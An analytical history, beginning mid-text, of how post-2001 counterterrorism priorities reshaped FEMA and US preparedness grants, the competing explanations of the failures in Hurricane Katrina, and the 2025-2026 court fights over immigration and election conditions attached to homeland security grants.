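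Later in 2003 the DHS Secretary, Tom Ridge, proposed moving most of the remaining state and local grants to the Office for Domestic Preparedness. Ridge and his aides thought that preparedness in an age of terrorism needed a law enforcement component, and that FEMA should concentrate on response and recovery. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, warned him that separating preparedness from response could make the response "ineffective and uncoordinated" and would shatter morale. Ridge went ahead, and the Emergency Management Performance Grant left FEMA in March 2004. Brown was more reassuring in public, telling a congressional subcommittee that month that Bush's budget would help FEMA continue its traditional role in disasters of every kind (*Statement of Michael D. Brown*).

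FEMA also lost work that the law had assigned to it. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 made it responsible for combining the government's emergency plans into a national response plan, but DHS gave the job first to the Transportation Security Administration, which hired a contractor, and then to the Secretary's own staff. Brown calculated that FEMA's operating budget, excluding disaster relief, had shrunk permanently by 14.8 percent since 2003, and that FEMA had lost a further $80 million in fiscal 2003 and $90 million in fiscal 2004. He was arguing for the return of his agency's functions, so his figures aren't neutral. The Slate article gives a smaller sum, $77.9 million moved from FEMA to other DHS programmes by the middle of 2005.

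Defenders of the merger argued that the Secretary could now reinforce FEMA with people and equipment from elsewhere in DHS, all under one command. In July 2005, Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, proposed moving FEMA's remaining preparedness work into a new, separate directorate. The International Association of Fire Chiefs welcomed the plan, but the emergency managers' association opposed it.

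### Warnings before Katrina

Witt, Clinton's FEMA director, told Congress in March 2004 that the reorganisation had weakened the country's ability to respond to disasters of all types. He said FEMA could not have done as well under him if layers of bureaucracy had separated him from the White House. In January 2005 Tierney told a conference in Kobe that preparedness for natural and technological disasters had become far less important in public policy. She thought the new programmes were encouraging police and health agencies to plan within their own fields instead of together.

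The most specific warnings came from David Liebersbach, president of the National Emergency Management Association, which represents state emergency managers. Several hurricanes struck the southeastern United States in September 2004, and he considered the response a success. But he told a House subcommittee in April 2005 that it had depended on programmes from before the reorganisation. He said "we will fail the way we are going" if the same thing happened in five years' time.

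On July 27 he wrote to the senators who oversaw DHS that the department had forgotten FEMA's mission of preparing for all types of disaster. About three weeks later, and two weeks before Katrina struck, he and colleagues told Chertoff in person that DHS was weakening emergency management, "with potentially disastrous consequences".

Liebersbach's members stood to gain from larger all-hazards grants, and Witt was defending his own record. Their forecasts still deserve some weight because they made them before the event and gave a mechanism: trained staff would leave, and the older programmes would decay. The 2004 hurricanes are evidence against the forecasts, since FEMA handled them after more than a year inside DHS. Liebersbach's explanation was that the decay took time.

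### The case for putting terrorism first

A new threat that responders have little capacity to handle may deserve most of the new money even if it is not the largest threat. Responders had decades of experience with storms and fires, but very few had ever dealt with a nerve agent. If the first purchases against any threat do the most good, a dollar spent on chemical detectors in 2002 could have reduced expected harm more than another dollar spent on hurricane planning. DHS officials made a similar argument when they said they were less worried about planning for natural disasters, for which they had a great deal of experience and actuarial data. Twelve of the responder departments that GAO interviewed also named radiological and biological attacks among the events they were least prepared for.

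This argument justifies a burst of spending on terrorism better than it justifies a permanent share of 70 percent, because the advantage of early purchases wears off as departments stock up. It also doesn't justify cutting FEMA's budget or its mitigation programmes. And it needs at least a rough probability of attack, which DHS had declined to estimate. GAO added that there were no comparable standards for measuring how well responders performed, so it was hard to know what the grants had achieved. Without such standards, nobody could tell when the early purchases were complete.

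Critics also used weak numbers. In *FEMAs Changing Priorities Since September 11, 2001*, Nicholson (2005) supported his claim that funding was imbalanced by citing the 60,000 people killed worldwide by natural and accidental disasters in 2003. About two-thirds of them died in one earthquake in Bam, Iran, which has little bearing on how to divide American grants.

The other defence was that local governments could buy equipment that was useful in both attacks and natural disasters. Suzanne Mencer, a former head of the Office for Domestic Preparedness, said a city could use a grant to buy equipment for natural disasters as long as it would also help in an attack. Her former colleague Tim Beres said that grants had paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment in fiscal 2004, including $925 million for communications and $140 million for chemical protection suits. States and cities planned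 to spend about $2 billion on equipment that year under the two largest terrorism programmes. If the figures are comparable, nearly half of it went on radios and similar systems, which are useful in any disaster. Because so much of this equipment had both uses, terrorism's 71 percent share of the grants overstates how much was specific to terrorism.

DHS officials said the grants had allowed dual use even before 2005, but local officials didn't always find the rules that flexible. DHS officials promoted greater flexibility that year after states and localities complained. Don Greene, an emergency manager in Shelby County, Alabama, got $250,000 for chemical warfare suits but was refused money for an operations centre that would have improved communications during tornadoes. An operations centre would also help in an attack, but the grants generally excluded construction.

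Dual use also worked in only one direction, much as it had under civil defence. A city could buy equipment that was useful in an attack, whether or not it also helped in a flood, but not equipment that was useful only in a flood. Terry Ebbert, the homeland security director of New Orleans, asked to buy inexpensive flat-bottomed aluminium boats so that police and firefighters could rescue people trapped by flooding, but his request was denied.

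## Hurricane Katrina and the dispute over its causes, 2005 to 2006

Hurricane Katrina reached Louisiana on August 29, 2005, as a strong Category 3 storm, on a scale that runs from 1 to 5. Several levees protecting New Orleans failed, and much of the city flooded. By January 2006 the official toll was 1,326 deaths, including 1,096 in Louisiana and 228 in Mississippi, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Review of FEMA's Disaster Management Activities* (2006). More than 700,000 people had to leave their homes.

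FEMA had moved staff and supplies towards the coast before the storm, but the disaster overwhelmed it for the first week. Staff tracked supplies with paper forms and improvised spreadsheets, and could not follow most of the states' requests through to delivery. Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist who studied how organisations fail, collected other examples of FEMA's failures. FEMA sent 91,000 tons of ice across the country in 4,000 trucks and never delivered most of it. People waited at the New Orleans convention centre without food or water from Monday. On Thursday evening FEMA's director, Michael Brown, told a television interviewer that the federal government had learned of them only that day.

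Some of the delays came directly from counterterrorism rules. Evacuation flights slowed sharply while officials looked for more than 50 air marshals and enough security screeners. Searchers also confiscated evacuees' canned rations because the cans might contain explosives. Critics saw these rules as a sign that four years of putting terrorism first had left the government less able to respond to any natural disaster.

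### Perrow's and Tierney's explanations

Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, argued that presidents had twice turned FEMA towards national security, under Reagan and again under George W. Bush, and that its disaster work had deteriorated each time. He attributed the damage after 2001 partly to shrinking funds for natural disasters while counterterrorism spending soared, the departure of experienced staff, some to private contractors, and the FEMA director's loss of cabinet status. He also thought the new Department of Homeland Security had done harm by imposing central command on an agency whose field staff need freedom to improvise.

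Perrow suggested that low morale then spread downwards as political appointees replaced experienced managers. Staff lost confidence and began to protect their careers by sticking to the rules. This would explain why FEMA turned away volunteer doctors who weren't licensed in the state and withheld help from local officials whose fax machines were too damaged to send the request forms.

Perrow called it a persuasive explanation that Katrina was simply too big to handle. But he expected an overwhelmed agency to fail through panic or unfamiliar tasks, and he saw officials insisting on inappropriate paperwork instead. This inference is shaky because people under extreme pressure may also fall back on routine, and Perrow admitted that he knew of no research to support his account of morale. He was writing in October 2005, largely from news reports, and said that much more research was needed.

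He also questioned the best evidence that FEMA was still working well, which was its handling of four hurricanes in Florida in 2004. Those storms were less severe than Katrina, so FEMA's decline may have gone unnoticed. Florida was also important to Bush's re-election, and FEMA approved more than $31 million for residents the hurricanes had not affected.

Kathleen Tierney, who had warned in January 2005 that preparedness for natural disasters was losing ground, focused more on who was doing the planning. In *The Red Pill*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, she argued that military, police and intelligence agencies and their contractors had taken over emergency planning after September 11. Almost no emergency managers or disaster researchers took part. FEMA staff complained that they couldn't get a hearing in DHS "because we don't carry guns". By her account, DHS included the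 hurricane and earthquake scenarios in its list of 15 only because a few senior officials kept pressing for them.

Tierney thought this militarised planning led officials to see survivors as a danger to control, although research had long shown that ordinary people carry out much of the rescue work. There is some evidence that fear of disorder slowed the response. Louisiana officials told the House committee that wrote *A Failure of Initiative* that about 1,000 FEMA employees were on their way to New Orleans on August 31, and that many turned back because of security concerns. But the press was reporting rumours of violence at the time, and these could have frightened even an agency with no connection to homeland security.

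Tierney complicated the critique by conceding that Witt's FEMA was an anomaly and that the agency had returned to "business as usual" under his successor, Joe Allbaugh, who took over in early 2001. Birkland also dates the decline to before September 11. The Bush administration dropped Witt's Project Impact within weeks of taking office, and Brown explained later that year that officials saw little value in it. Birkland acknowledged that little data existed on whether it worked. Allbaugh told Congress that many people feared disaster aid had become "an oversized entitlement program". These decisions came from a belief, unrelated to terrorism, that states should do more and the federal government less.

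### What the official inquiries concluded

The House, the Senate, the White House and the DHS inspector general all investigated. The inspector general came closest to endorsing the critique, concluding that terrorism had overshadowed natural hazards since September 11 "both in perception and in application". According to Birkland, the White House review, *The Federal Response to Hurricane Katrina* (2006), argued that the storm may well have overwhelmed any authority. The House committee made both arguments, concluding that FEMA's staffing, training and organisation had made an inadequate response to a disaster of Katrina's size "all but inevitable", but that the same federal system would have succeeded in a smaller one.

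There is strong evidence that FEMA was short of staff when Katrina struck. About 500 of its roughly 2,500 permanent positions were vacant, eight of its ten regional directors were acting, and the heads of its preparedness, response and recovery divisions had all left since 2003. The inspector general found that vacancies had existed for years but had increased after FEMA joined DHS. The House committee attributed the departures partly to low job satisfaction and partly to an ageing workforce, so FEMA would have lost some of these people anyway.

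FEMA's national emergency response teams, which take charge of federal operations at the scene of a major disaster, had also weakened. The Senate committee's chapter *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)* records that each team had shrunk from between 125 and 175 members after September 11 to about 25. In June 2004 the agency's senior field officers warned Brown that the teams had "zero funding for training, exercises, or team equipment". The team that went to New Orleans was new and had never trained together. The timing fits the merger better than the shift to terrorism itself, because the teams held three or four major exercises after the attacks and lost their training money only later.

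The budget evidence is weaker than critics supposed. Brown had complained that FEMA lost about $170 million from its operating budget in fiscal 2003 and 2004, while senior DHS and White House budget officials denied that there had been any cut. DHS gave the House committee a breakdown:

| Where the money went, fiscal 2003 and 2004 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Inspector general's audits and investigations of disaster relief | $43 million |
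| Preparedness work transferred to other offices | $39 million |
| Start-up costs of DHS, from money left over from the 2002 Olympics | $31 million |
| Other start-up costs, management and shared services | $51 million |
| Transportation Security Administration shortfall | $5.5 million |

Only the last two rows, about $57 million, look like a clear loss to FEMA, and most of that paid for setting up and running the new department rather than fighting terrorism. Anyone who thinks FEMA should have kept its preparedness work would add the $39 million. Even then, the merger's overheads cost FEMA more than any direct transfer to counterterrorism.

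The inspector general's review reports on one page that federal funding for all-hazards preparedness was falling and on another that it was holding steady. Its figures for Louisiana show the main emergency management grant rising from $4.0 million in fiscal 2000 to $5.8 million in fiscal 2005. Those figures include the state's matching contribution, which FEMA was phasing in over those years, so some of the increase was probably Louisiana's own money. State officials said the grant went mostly to salaries and overheads and covered about half of what they needed. Louisiana's emergency planners were short of money, but these figures don't show that the rise in terrorism grants had left them with less.

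FEMA's own exercises began to decline well before September 11. The agency stopped running large-scale ones in 1998, under Witt, because some of its staff thought smaller exercises would be more useful. By 2005 its exercise budget had fallen by more than 90 percent in ten years, to under $200,000, while a single large exercise cost at least $500,000. One employee worked on planning exercises. FEMA now relied on exercises run by others, and terrorism did shape those. The Defense Department's exercises usually combined a natural disaster with at least one attack, such as a radioactive "dirty bomb" going off as a hurricane hit Texas.

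The inquiries also had to decide whether FEMA belonged in DHS. In July 2002, researchers at the Brookings Institution had predicted that a merged FEMA would become worse at handling natural disasters as other tasks took up its time and attention. That December, FEMA's acting inspector general, Richard Skinner, reported that members of Congress feared its disaster missions would be "diluted" in a much larger organisation.

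The Senate committee blamed DHS's leaders for separating preparedness from response, and found no evidence that FEMA's place in the department was itself a problem. When FEMA lost control of grants to the states, it also lost influence over their plans and exercises. Alabama's emergency management director testified that his office now saw FEMA staff only during disasters. The senators wanted to keep FEMA in DHS, partly because state officials would otherwise need one system for storms and another for terrorist attacks. Skinner, by then the inspector general of DHS, agreed that removing FEMA would only transfer the problem.

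Many members of Congress disagreed. The Congressional Research Service (2006) counted nine reorganisation bills by April 2006, seven of which would have made FEMA independent again. The Senate committee's full report, *Hurricane Katrina*, proposed a new preparedness and response authority within DHS. Later that year, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Act, which reorganised FEMA and gave it back its preparedness work. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina* summarises the act and five other laws.

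### Levees, local officials and leadership

The failure of the levees is the most obvious alternative explanation. Nearly five times as many people died in Louisiana as in Mississippi, where wind and a storm surge of up to 34 feet caused the damage, rather than failed levees. Shipping channels had funnelled the surge towards the levees east of New Orleans, and the Army Corps of Engineers and the local levee boards had been unsure which of them was responsible for inspections and repairs. If FEMA had spent less on terrorism and more on hurricanes, its rescuers and planners might have been better prepared, but the levees would still have failed. But the breaches can't explain the 228 deaths in Mississippi or the days survivors waited for help.

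State and local officials also failed. Birkland noted that New Orleans mayor Ray Nagin and his staff did not carry out the city's emergency plan, and that the city had far less capacity than it needed. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that Louisiana had responded less effectively than Alabama and Mississippi, and concluded in *FEMA, DHS, and Katrina* (2006) that state policies and capacities must matter as well as federal ones. All three states had the same FEMA and similar federal grant rules, so federal priorities alone can't explain the differences between them. The comparison is imperfect, because neither Alabama nor Mississippi had to evacuate a flooded city the size of New Orleans. DHS Secretary Michael Chertoff eventually said that most of the problems had been in FEMA.

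FEMA's leaders were another weakness. Before joining the agency in 2001, Brown had been a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association for about ten years and had almost no experience of emergency management. His acting deputy, Patrick Rhode, who ran headquarters while Brown was on the Gulf Coast, had organised events for Bush's 2000 campaign. Eric Tolbert, who directed FEMA's response division until February 2005, said that nobody in the agency's senior ranks knew its history or understood the profession. He exaggerated somewhat, since several of the managers just below Brown had decades of experience in emergency work. David Walker, the head of GAO, told the Senate committee that whether FEMA had good leaders and enough resources would probably matter more than whether it was part of DHS.

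Weitz also criticised Chertoff for acting too late. The National Response Plan put him, as DHS Secretary, in charge of the response to a catastrophe, but he did not invoke it until August 30, more than a day after landfall. Invoking it earlier would have let FEMA send far more help without waiting for states to request it, though Weitz cautioned that the storm might have destroyed whatever arrived early.

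This explanation overlaps with the critique. DHS took the job of writing the plan away from FEMA and published it only in December 2004, and the inspector general found that FEMA's efforts to adjust to it significantly impeded the initial response. A better Secretary might have acted sooner, but the confusion about who was in charge came partly from the post-September 11 reorganisation.

### How much capacity FEMA had to lose

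The inspector general found no sign that FEMA had planned specifically for catastrophic natural disasters before 2001, apart from hurricane evacuation studies, though the critics assumed it had once been able to handle a catastrophe. Scott Wells, a senior FEMA official in Louisiana during Katrina, said the agency was "not organized to do very large response operations". A dozen studies since 1992 had found problems with the reservists who make up most of its workforce in a disaster. FEMA had about 4,000 of them when Katrina struck, and usually only 40 to 50 percent were available.

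FEMA's urban search and rescue teams had relied on second-hand equipment until the September 11 attacks and had no vehicles of their own until 2004. Some of the agency's capabilities had therefore improved during the years when critics said it was decaying. But in 2005 the teams still could not carry out water rescues, the skill New Orleans needed most.

Weitz objected more generally that comparing spending on terrorism and on natural disasters cannot show that FEMA neglected disasters, because most emergency capabilities work against both, as GAO had found. His point holds for radios and command centres, but it applies less to what was missing in Katrina. The response teams and reservists would also have been useful after an attack, so their decline looks like neglect of shared capacity rather than a shift of resources from hurricanes to terrorism. Water rescue and a plan for a flooded New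 Orleans were specific to the hazard, and general preparedness spending had provided neither.

Weitz and James Carafano defended the merger but accepted that placing FEMA in DHS had created shortfalls. In a December 2005 paper for the Heritage Foundation, which the House committee summarised, they argued that Chertoff's reorganisation would fix many of these. They differed from Perrow and Tierney mainly over the remedy.

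### Hurricane Pam

The plan for New Orleans is the clearest case of work that FEMA could have finished before Katrina with more money. In 2001 the agency ranked a major hurricane there among the three most likely catastrophic disasters in the country. Its director asked for a planning project, and the agency paid a contractor $99,000 to collect existing plans, maps and data. Its response division then asked for another $4.5 million in the fiscal 2005 budget to plan for five of the country's highest-risk communities, but did not get the money.

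The project resumed in 2004 after Louisiana officials briefed a senior member of the administration, who insisted that the state and FEMA produce a plan. FEMA still had no extra money for the project, so it cut other programmes to fund it. For eight days in July, more than 350 people from federal, state and local agencies and voluntary groups worked through a scenario called Hurricane Pam, in which a slow-moving Category 3 storm flooded New Orleans. They drafted a 15-part plan covering tasks such as search and rescue, shelter, temporary medical care and draining the city.

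Lack of money delayed the follow-up meetings. The last took place in August 2005, and the plan was still a draft when Katrina struck that month. A second series, planned for April 2005, was to cover transport, communications, feeding and security, among other subjects, but FEMA's leaders never approved the funding. The inspector general noted that problems in these areas emerged after Katrina and that there had been little or no planning for them.

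FEMA spent $1.5 million on Pam and all its follow-up sessions. Police and other agencies spent more than that on overtime alone for the 2005 Super Bowl in Jacksonville, and DHS helped pay for it. In 2004, FEMA's response division asked for $20 million to write ten plans for catastrophes and finish the one for New Orleans. That was less than 1 percent of the almost $2.4 billion that DHS's main terrorism grant programmes received in fiscal 2005.

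These comparisons are good evidence of misallocation, even though nobody knows the probability of a terrorist attack. The government had already judged the hurricane likely and its consequences catastrophic. Planning for it had barely begun, so the first few million dollars could have helped a great deal. Moving 1 percent of the terrorism grants would have reduced protection against attacks only slightly, unless the purchases given up were unusually valuable.

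The argument has a gap, though, because the records show that DHS and the White House budget office refused several of FEMA's requests, but not that they did so to pay for counterterrorism. FEMA itself also chose not to fund the second round of Pam sessions.

### Whether different priorities would have saved lives

A finished plan would have helped only if officials had the means and the will to carry it out. New Orleans already had an emergency plan that its leaders did not follow. The second round of Pam might have identified the buses and drivers needed to evacuate people without cars, but someone would still have had to secure them and order the evacuation in time. William Carwile, who led FEMA's operations in Mississippi, believed that trained teams whose members had worked together would have made some positive difference. He was lucky that many of his colleagues in Mississippi had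 served with him earlier on a national team.

The House inquiry concluded that deaths and suffering might have been avoided if the government had learned from September 11 and prepared more actively, according to *House Report Slams Katrina Disaster Preparation*, an Associated Press report in The New York Sun. This conclusion concerns how the government used its warnings, and it includes no estimate of how many lives more preparedness money for hurricanes would have saved.

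Such an estimate would depend on when and where people died. Faster boats and better logistics could have saved people waiting on roofs or in hospitals. People who drowned soon after the levees broke needed an earlier evacuation or stronger levees, and neither was mainly FEMA's job. Birkland thought that the emphasis on terrorism had significantly degraded the country's ability to deal with natural disasters. He also thought that Katrina might have overwhelmed even Witt's FEMA, and both could be true.

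## Federal preparedness grants after the Katrina reforms, 2006 to 2026

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of October 2006 reversed much of what emergency managers had objected to in the DHS merger. But it left the largest grants tied to terrorism, and Congress made that tie permanent a year later. FEMA ended up running both the terrorism grants and the all-hazards grants but could not move money between them.

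### What the 2006 Act changed

The Act made FEMA a distinct entity within DHS and returned to it the preparedness work that Ridge and Chertoff had moved elsewhere. It also made such transfers harder to repeat, because the DHS Secretary may not "substantially or significantly reduce" FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions unless a later Act of Congress specifically allows it. The states that sued FEMA in July 2026 rely on this provision in the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which also sets out the grant laws in detail.

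The same Act made permanent the Emergency Management Performance Grant, which pays for planners and operations centres. Each state gets 0.75 percent of the appropriation, some territories get 0.25 percent, and FEMA divides the rest by population. DHS had split the early terrorism grants in much the same way, which the 9/11 Commission criticised. The formula suits a general grant better than a terrorism grant, since every state has emergencies, but it does not adjust for a state's hazards, so Louisiana gets no more than a state with the same population and no hurricanes.

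In 2007 Congress passed a law to carry out the Commission's recommendations, which made the Homeland Security Grant Program permanent. The law requires FEMA to divide its state and urban grants according to the "relative threat, vulnerability, and consequences from acts of terrorism". Congress therefore accepted the Commission's argument for allocating money by risk, but only for the risk of terrorism. It also kept a guaranteed minimum for each state. In fiscal 2026, 16 of the 26 plaintiffs in the states' lawsuit were due exactly $4,362,750 from the state programme, which is evidently that minimum. Vermont and North Carolina were both due this amount, though North Carolina has more than fifteen times as many people.

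The complaint gives these allocations for the 25 states and the District of Columbia that sued:

| Grant | Purpose | Fiscal 2026 allocation to the 26 plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Program | Preparing states for terrorism | $242 million |
| Urban Area Security Initiative | Preparing high-risk cities for terrorism | $461 million |
| Operation Stonegarden | Security along land and water borders | $38 million |
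| Emergency Management Performance Grant | Emergency management for any hazard | $181 million |

The first three make up the Homeland Security Grant Program and total $741 million, about four times the emergency management grant. The imbalance was much larger in 2005, when the three main terrorism programmes received about 13 times as much as the emergency management grant. The national ratio is probably below four, because the plaintiffs include New York and California, whose cities receive much of the urban money.

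The gap between terrorism grants and the emergency management grant narrowed after 2005 as the former fell and the latter grew. The Homeland Security Grant Program now has a little more than $1 billion a year, according to Smart Cities Dive, while its predecessors had almost $2.4 billion in 2005, before adjusting for inflation. The emergency management grant had $180 million for the whole country in 2005, and the 26 plaintiffs alone now get that much. These figures leave out a separate grant that protects places such as synagogues and schools from attack, which the states put at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Including it would make the current gap wider. The law fixed the purpose of the terrorism money, but Congress sets the amount every year and let it fall after 2005.

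States also continued to spend grants on dual-use capabilities. Rhode Island spends part of its state terrorism grant on specialised teams that can search for people lost in the wilderness and respond to an attack on a port. New Jersey has used its grants for a statewide radio system and for urban search and rescue. The emergency management grant pays for less visible work that was underfunded before Katrina, including hurricane response plans and the salaries of the planners who write them.

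### Executive Order 14239

On March 18, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told officials to abandon the all-hazards approach. The order, published as the White House's *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness*, gave his national security adviser three main tasks:

- within 90 days, publish a National Resilience Strategy setting out priorities for making the country more resilient;
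- within 180 days, review critical infrastructure policy and recommend how to "shift from an all-hazards approach to a risk-informed approach";
- within 240 days, review preparedness and response policy and recommend how to "move away from an all-hazards approach".

Trump's March 2025 executive order on preparedness called for a review of existing policies, including HSPD-5, the 2003 directive in which Bush ordered a single all-hazards plan. Trump's order also called for a National Risk Register to quantify "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, related systems and their users. Officials were to use its figures in setting federal budget priorities and revise it at least every four years.

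"All-hazards" describes the range of threats an agency should plan for, but not how to rank them. DHS had an all-hazards policy in 2005 but was still distributing billions of dollars without, in GAO's judgement, a solid way of basing decisions on risk. A register that listed floods and attacks together, with a probability and a cost for each, would supply the estimates a budget needs. It would also give flood planners something definite to dispute, which DHS's scenarios did not.

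The order argues that states, localities and individuals manage preparedness best because they see the benefit of sound decisions directly. Many of the responders GAO interviewed in 2005 wanted more freedom in using their grants and would probably have agreed.

But the order treats "all-hazards" and "risk-informed" as alternatives without defining either. The two are compatible. A county can rank its hazards by risk and still buy one warning system for all of them, and federal law already requires FEMA to have a strategy that is both "risk-based" and "all-hazards". The order corrects a real fault if officials read it as a call for better estimates, but if they read it as permission to plan separately for each threat, they lose the savings that Quarantelli described. The register also covers only risks to infrastructure and its users, which suits a cyberattack or an earthquake better than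 an epidemic that does not damage infrastructure.

The order also could not change how Congress had divided the money. It leaves agencies' legal authority intact, so FEMA still had to distribute the terrorism grants by terrorism risk and the emergency management grant mostly by population. Neither formula compares one hazard with another, and a risk register would not affect either formula unless Congress rewrote it.

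Giving states more responsibility also works only if they can pay for it. The states suing FEMA argue that their emergency budgets are already largely committed and that federal grants typically pay for work that would otherwise not happen. They have an obvious interest in making this argument, but it is consistent with the shortage of money that Louisiana's planners reported before Katrina.

### Mitigation and the FEMA Review Council

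Trump had also set up a council in January 2025 to review FEMA, and the executive order directed officials to draw on its findings when they reviewed preparedness policy. The council approved its final report on May 7, 2026, almost six months after the policy review was due. The proposals that the Congressional Research Service summarised mostly concern aid after a disaster, flood insurance and FEMA's staffing, and would not change the terrorism grants.

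Some of the council's proposals would still affect which disasters get federal money. The council wants to raise the damage thresholds FEMA uses to judge whether the President should declare a major disaster. Both GAO and FEMA have found the current thresholds for rebuilding public facilities too low. Higher thresholds would leave states to pay for more of the small, frequent disasters and keep federal aid for the large ones. The council also wants to vary the federal share of rebuilding and mitigation costs to reward states that prepare.

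The council suggested giving priority to critical infrastructure and places that flood or burn repeatedly when spending money after a disaster to reduce damage from the next one. It did not discuss the future of mitigation funding before disasters, a notable gap because the administration had tried in 2025 to shut down FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC). BRIC pays for protection against natural disasters in advance. Rhode Island and 19 other states won a lawsuit against the shutdown that December, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General's *Attorney General Neronha, coalition secure win preventing Trump Administration from blocking billions* (2025).

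The Bush administration had also dropped Project Impact before September 11, so mitigation seems vulnerable whether or not it competes with terrorism preparedness for funding.

### Immigration terms and the cuts of September 2025

While the executive order was framed as empowering states, DHS was attaching new conditions to their grants. In spring 2025 it rewrote its standard terms to require recipients to certify that they would help enforce federal immigration law. The terms applied across DHS grants, so a state could in principle lose the money for its hurricane planners because of a policy about its jails.

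Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued over the immigration terms on DHS grants. DHS replied that the terms matched its core mission of enforcing immigration law, Rhode Island PBS reported. Judge William Smith, a George W. Bush appointee, ruled for the states on September 24. He found that DHS had not explained why every grant needed such terms, whatever its statutory purpose, and that the terms were "not reasonably related to the purposes of the grants". He also found them coercive and too vague to follow. The government appealed. In October, after the states complained that DHS was still attaching the terms, Smith accused the government of trying to "bully" the states (Ocean State Media's *Judge accuses Homeland Security of bullying states into accepting conditions*).

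FEMA then cut the grants themselves. On Saturday, September 27, three days after Smith's ruling, it sent out award notices for the Homeland Security Grant Program, according to a court filing by the California Attorney General (2025). Eleven states and the District of Columbia had expected about $492 million but received $250 million. FEMA gave the other $242 million to different states, according to the Rhode Island Attorney General.

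The 12 sued, and in December Judge Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, ordered DHS to restore the amounts it had originally promised. She found that FEMA had cut funding for "sanctuary" jurisdictions, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. She wrote that their status was "surely not among the factors that Congress considered" when it created a counterterrorism grant after September 11. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that she also cited a shooting at Brown University earlier that month, in which a gunman killed two students, as the kind of event for which the programme was vital.

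The states sometimes described the programme more broadly. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump-appointed judge* (2025), New York's attorney general, Letitia James, welcomed the ruling and said the grants help governments prepare for "natural disasters, terrorist attacks, and other emergencies". That fairly describes how states use much of the equipment, but in court the words about terrorism were what helped them.

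On December 23, 2025, states won another case over emergency management and homeland security grants, this time in Oregon. The government appealed in February 2026 but dropped the appeal in May, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Emergency / Homeland Security Funding*. Local governments led by Chicago won a preliminary injunction against the grant conditions, and a court extended it to more cities and counties in March 2026. The government's appeal in that case was still pending as of an update to *Chicago v. Noem* (Mustafa, Pollard and Yoder, 2025).

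The dispute continued when DHS put nearly identical immigration terms into its grant conditions for fiscal 2026 and added a paragraph promising to consider whether the terms suited each grant. On October 7, 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia told the Rhode Island court that DHS was still violating the court's orders, according to Law360's *States Say DHS Tying Grants To Immigration Agenda, Again*.

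### Election rules and the 20 percent withholding

Grant conditions tied to voting policy began on a smaller scale. In August 2025 NPR reported that states might lose the share of the Homeland Security Grant Program set aside for election security, about $28 million or 3 percent of the programme, if they didn't follow the administration's voting policies (WBHM's *DHS to states*). Maine gave up roughly $130,000 rather than comply (Michigan Public, 2025).

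For fiscal 2026 FEMA raised the stakes. Its grant notice of June 24, 2026 still required recipients to spend only 3 percent of their state and urban grants on election security, but FEMA would withhold 20 percent of the whole award until they proved that they had met five conditions. They had to:

- plan a move from voting machines that count barcodes or QR codes to hand-marked paper ballots;
- audit 5 percent of votes by hand after each election;
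- reconcile the number of voters with the number of ballots;
- check the citizenship of everyone on the voter roll against a federal database within 120 days;
- check the citizenship of election workers.

Guidance in July added that a recipient who went on refusing might lose the entire award.

The administration tried to connect these rules to the purpose of the grant. The notice describes the citizenship checks as a way to prevent sabotage and close weaknesses that "terrorist or foreign actors" could exploit. An official statement quoted by WPLN, a Nashville radio station, read, "Election security is national security". DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin said that taxpayers should not reimburse states that refused to secure their elections, according to Axios' *Trump's "election integrity" threat* (2026).

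There is some case for including election security in the grant, since a foreign government could attack voting systems and the grant could already pay for their physical and cyber security. It is much harder to see how a hand count of ballots prepares anyone for a terrorist attack.

The 25 states and the District of Columbia sued in Rhode Island on July 23, with at least $148 million at stake. They challenged the election rules, the renewed immigration terms and a clause letting FEMA end grants that no longer fit its priorities. On August 17 six cities and counties in Tennessee, Texas and Ohio, led by Nashville, brought a narrower case in Washington. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the advocacy group Protect Democracy helped to bring, opens with the point that Congress created the programme to deal with terrorism and based its formula on the risk of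 attack.

Judge Amir Ali agreed on September 28. He wrote that Congress had not authorised the programme for election reforms that, whatever their merits, "are not advanced to prepare for or respond to 'acts of terrorism'" (Klasfeld (2026), in *Trump can't hold terror funds 'hostage' to coerce election reforms*). He struck down the election conditions nationwide, according to two of the plaintiffs' lawyers, Pruski and Lindgrensavage (2026), in *Big win for elections *and* national security*.

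Ali held that FEMA had exceeded its statutory authority, and added that the conditions would raise serious constitutional problems even if Congress had allowed them. Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the decision but called it limited in scope. Olson (2026) reports in *Another election meddling scheme blocked, for now* that within days DHS announced another plan to withhold money from places that didn't comply.

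### How the terrorism purpose worked in both directions

The words "acts of terrorism" had for two decades kept the largest preparedness grants from paying for things that were useful only in a flood, and in 2026 they also kept FEMA from using those grants to change how states run elections. Ali only had to compare the conditions with a short statement of purpose, not decide whether paper ballots were a good idea or how dangerous foreign interference was. The government's slogan would have been a better legal argument if Congress had created the programme to promote "national security".

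FEMA attached the election rules to the Homeland Security Grant Program rather than to the emergency management grant, and the program's narrow purpose may also have encouraged the attempt. Officials can more easily present a check on poll workers as a defence against sabotage than as preparation for a tornado. A security grant lets them justify such rules by defining security broadly, even if a court later decides that they defined it too broadly.

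Smith's ruling protected general emergency grants as well as terrorism grants, because immigration enforcement had no clear connection to either. Allocation formulas also offered some protection. McElroy could compare FEMA's cuts with the factors that Congress had listed, which would have been harder if FEMA had been free to divide the money as it liked. When FEMA gave itself the power in 2026 to end awards "for convenience", it exempted grants that Congress distributes by formula. A fixed formula can therefore help protect a broad all-hazards grant from some kinds of diversion, although the grant's broad purpose makes it harder for a judge to decide whether a condition serves that purpose.

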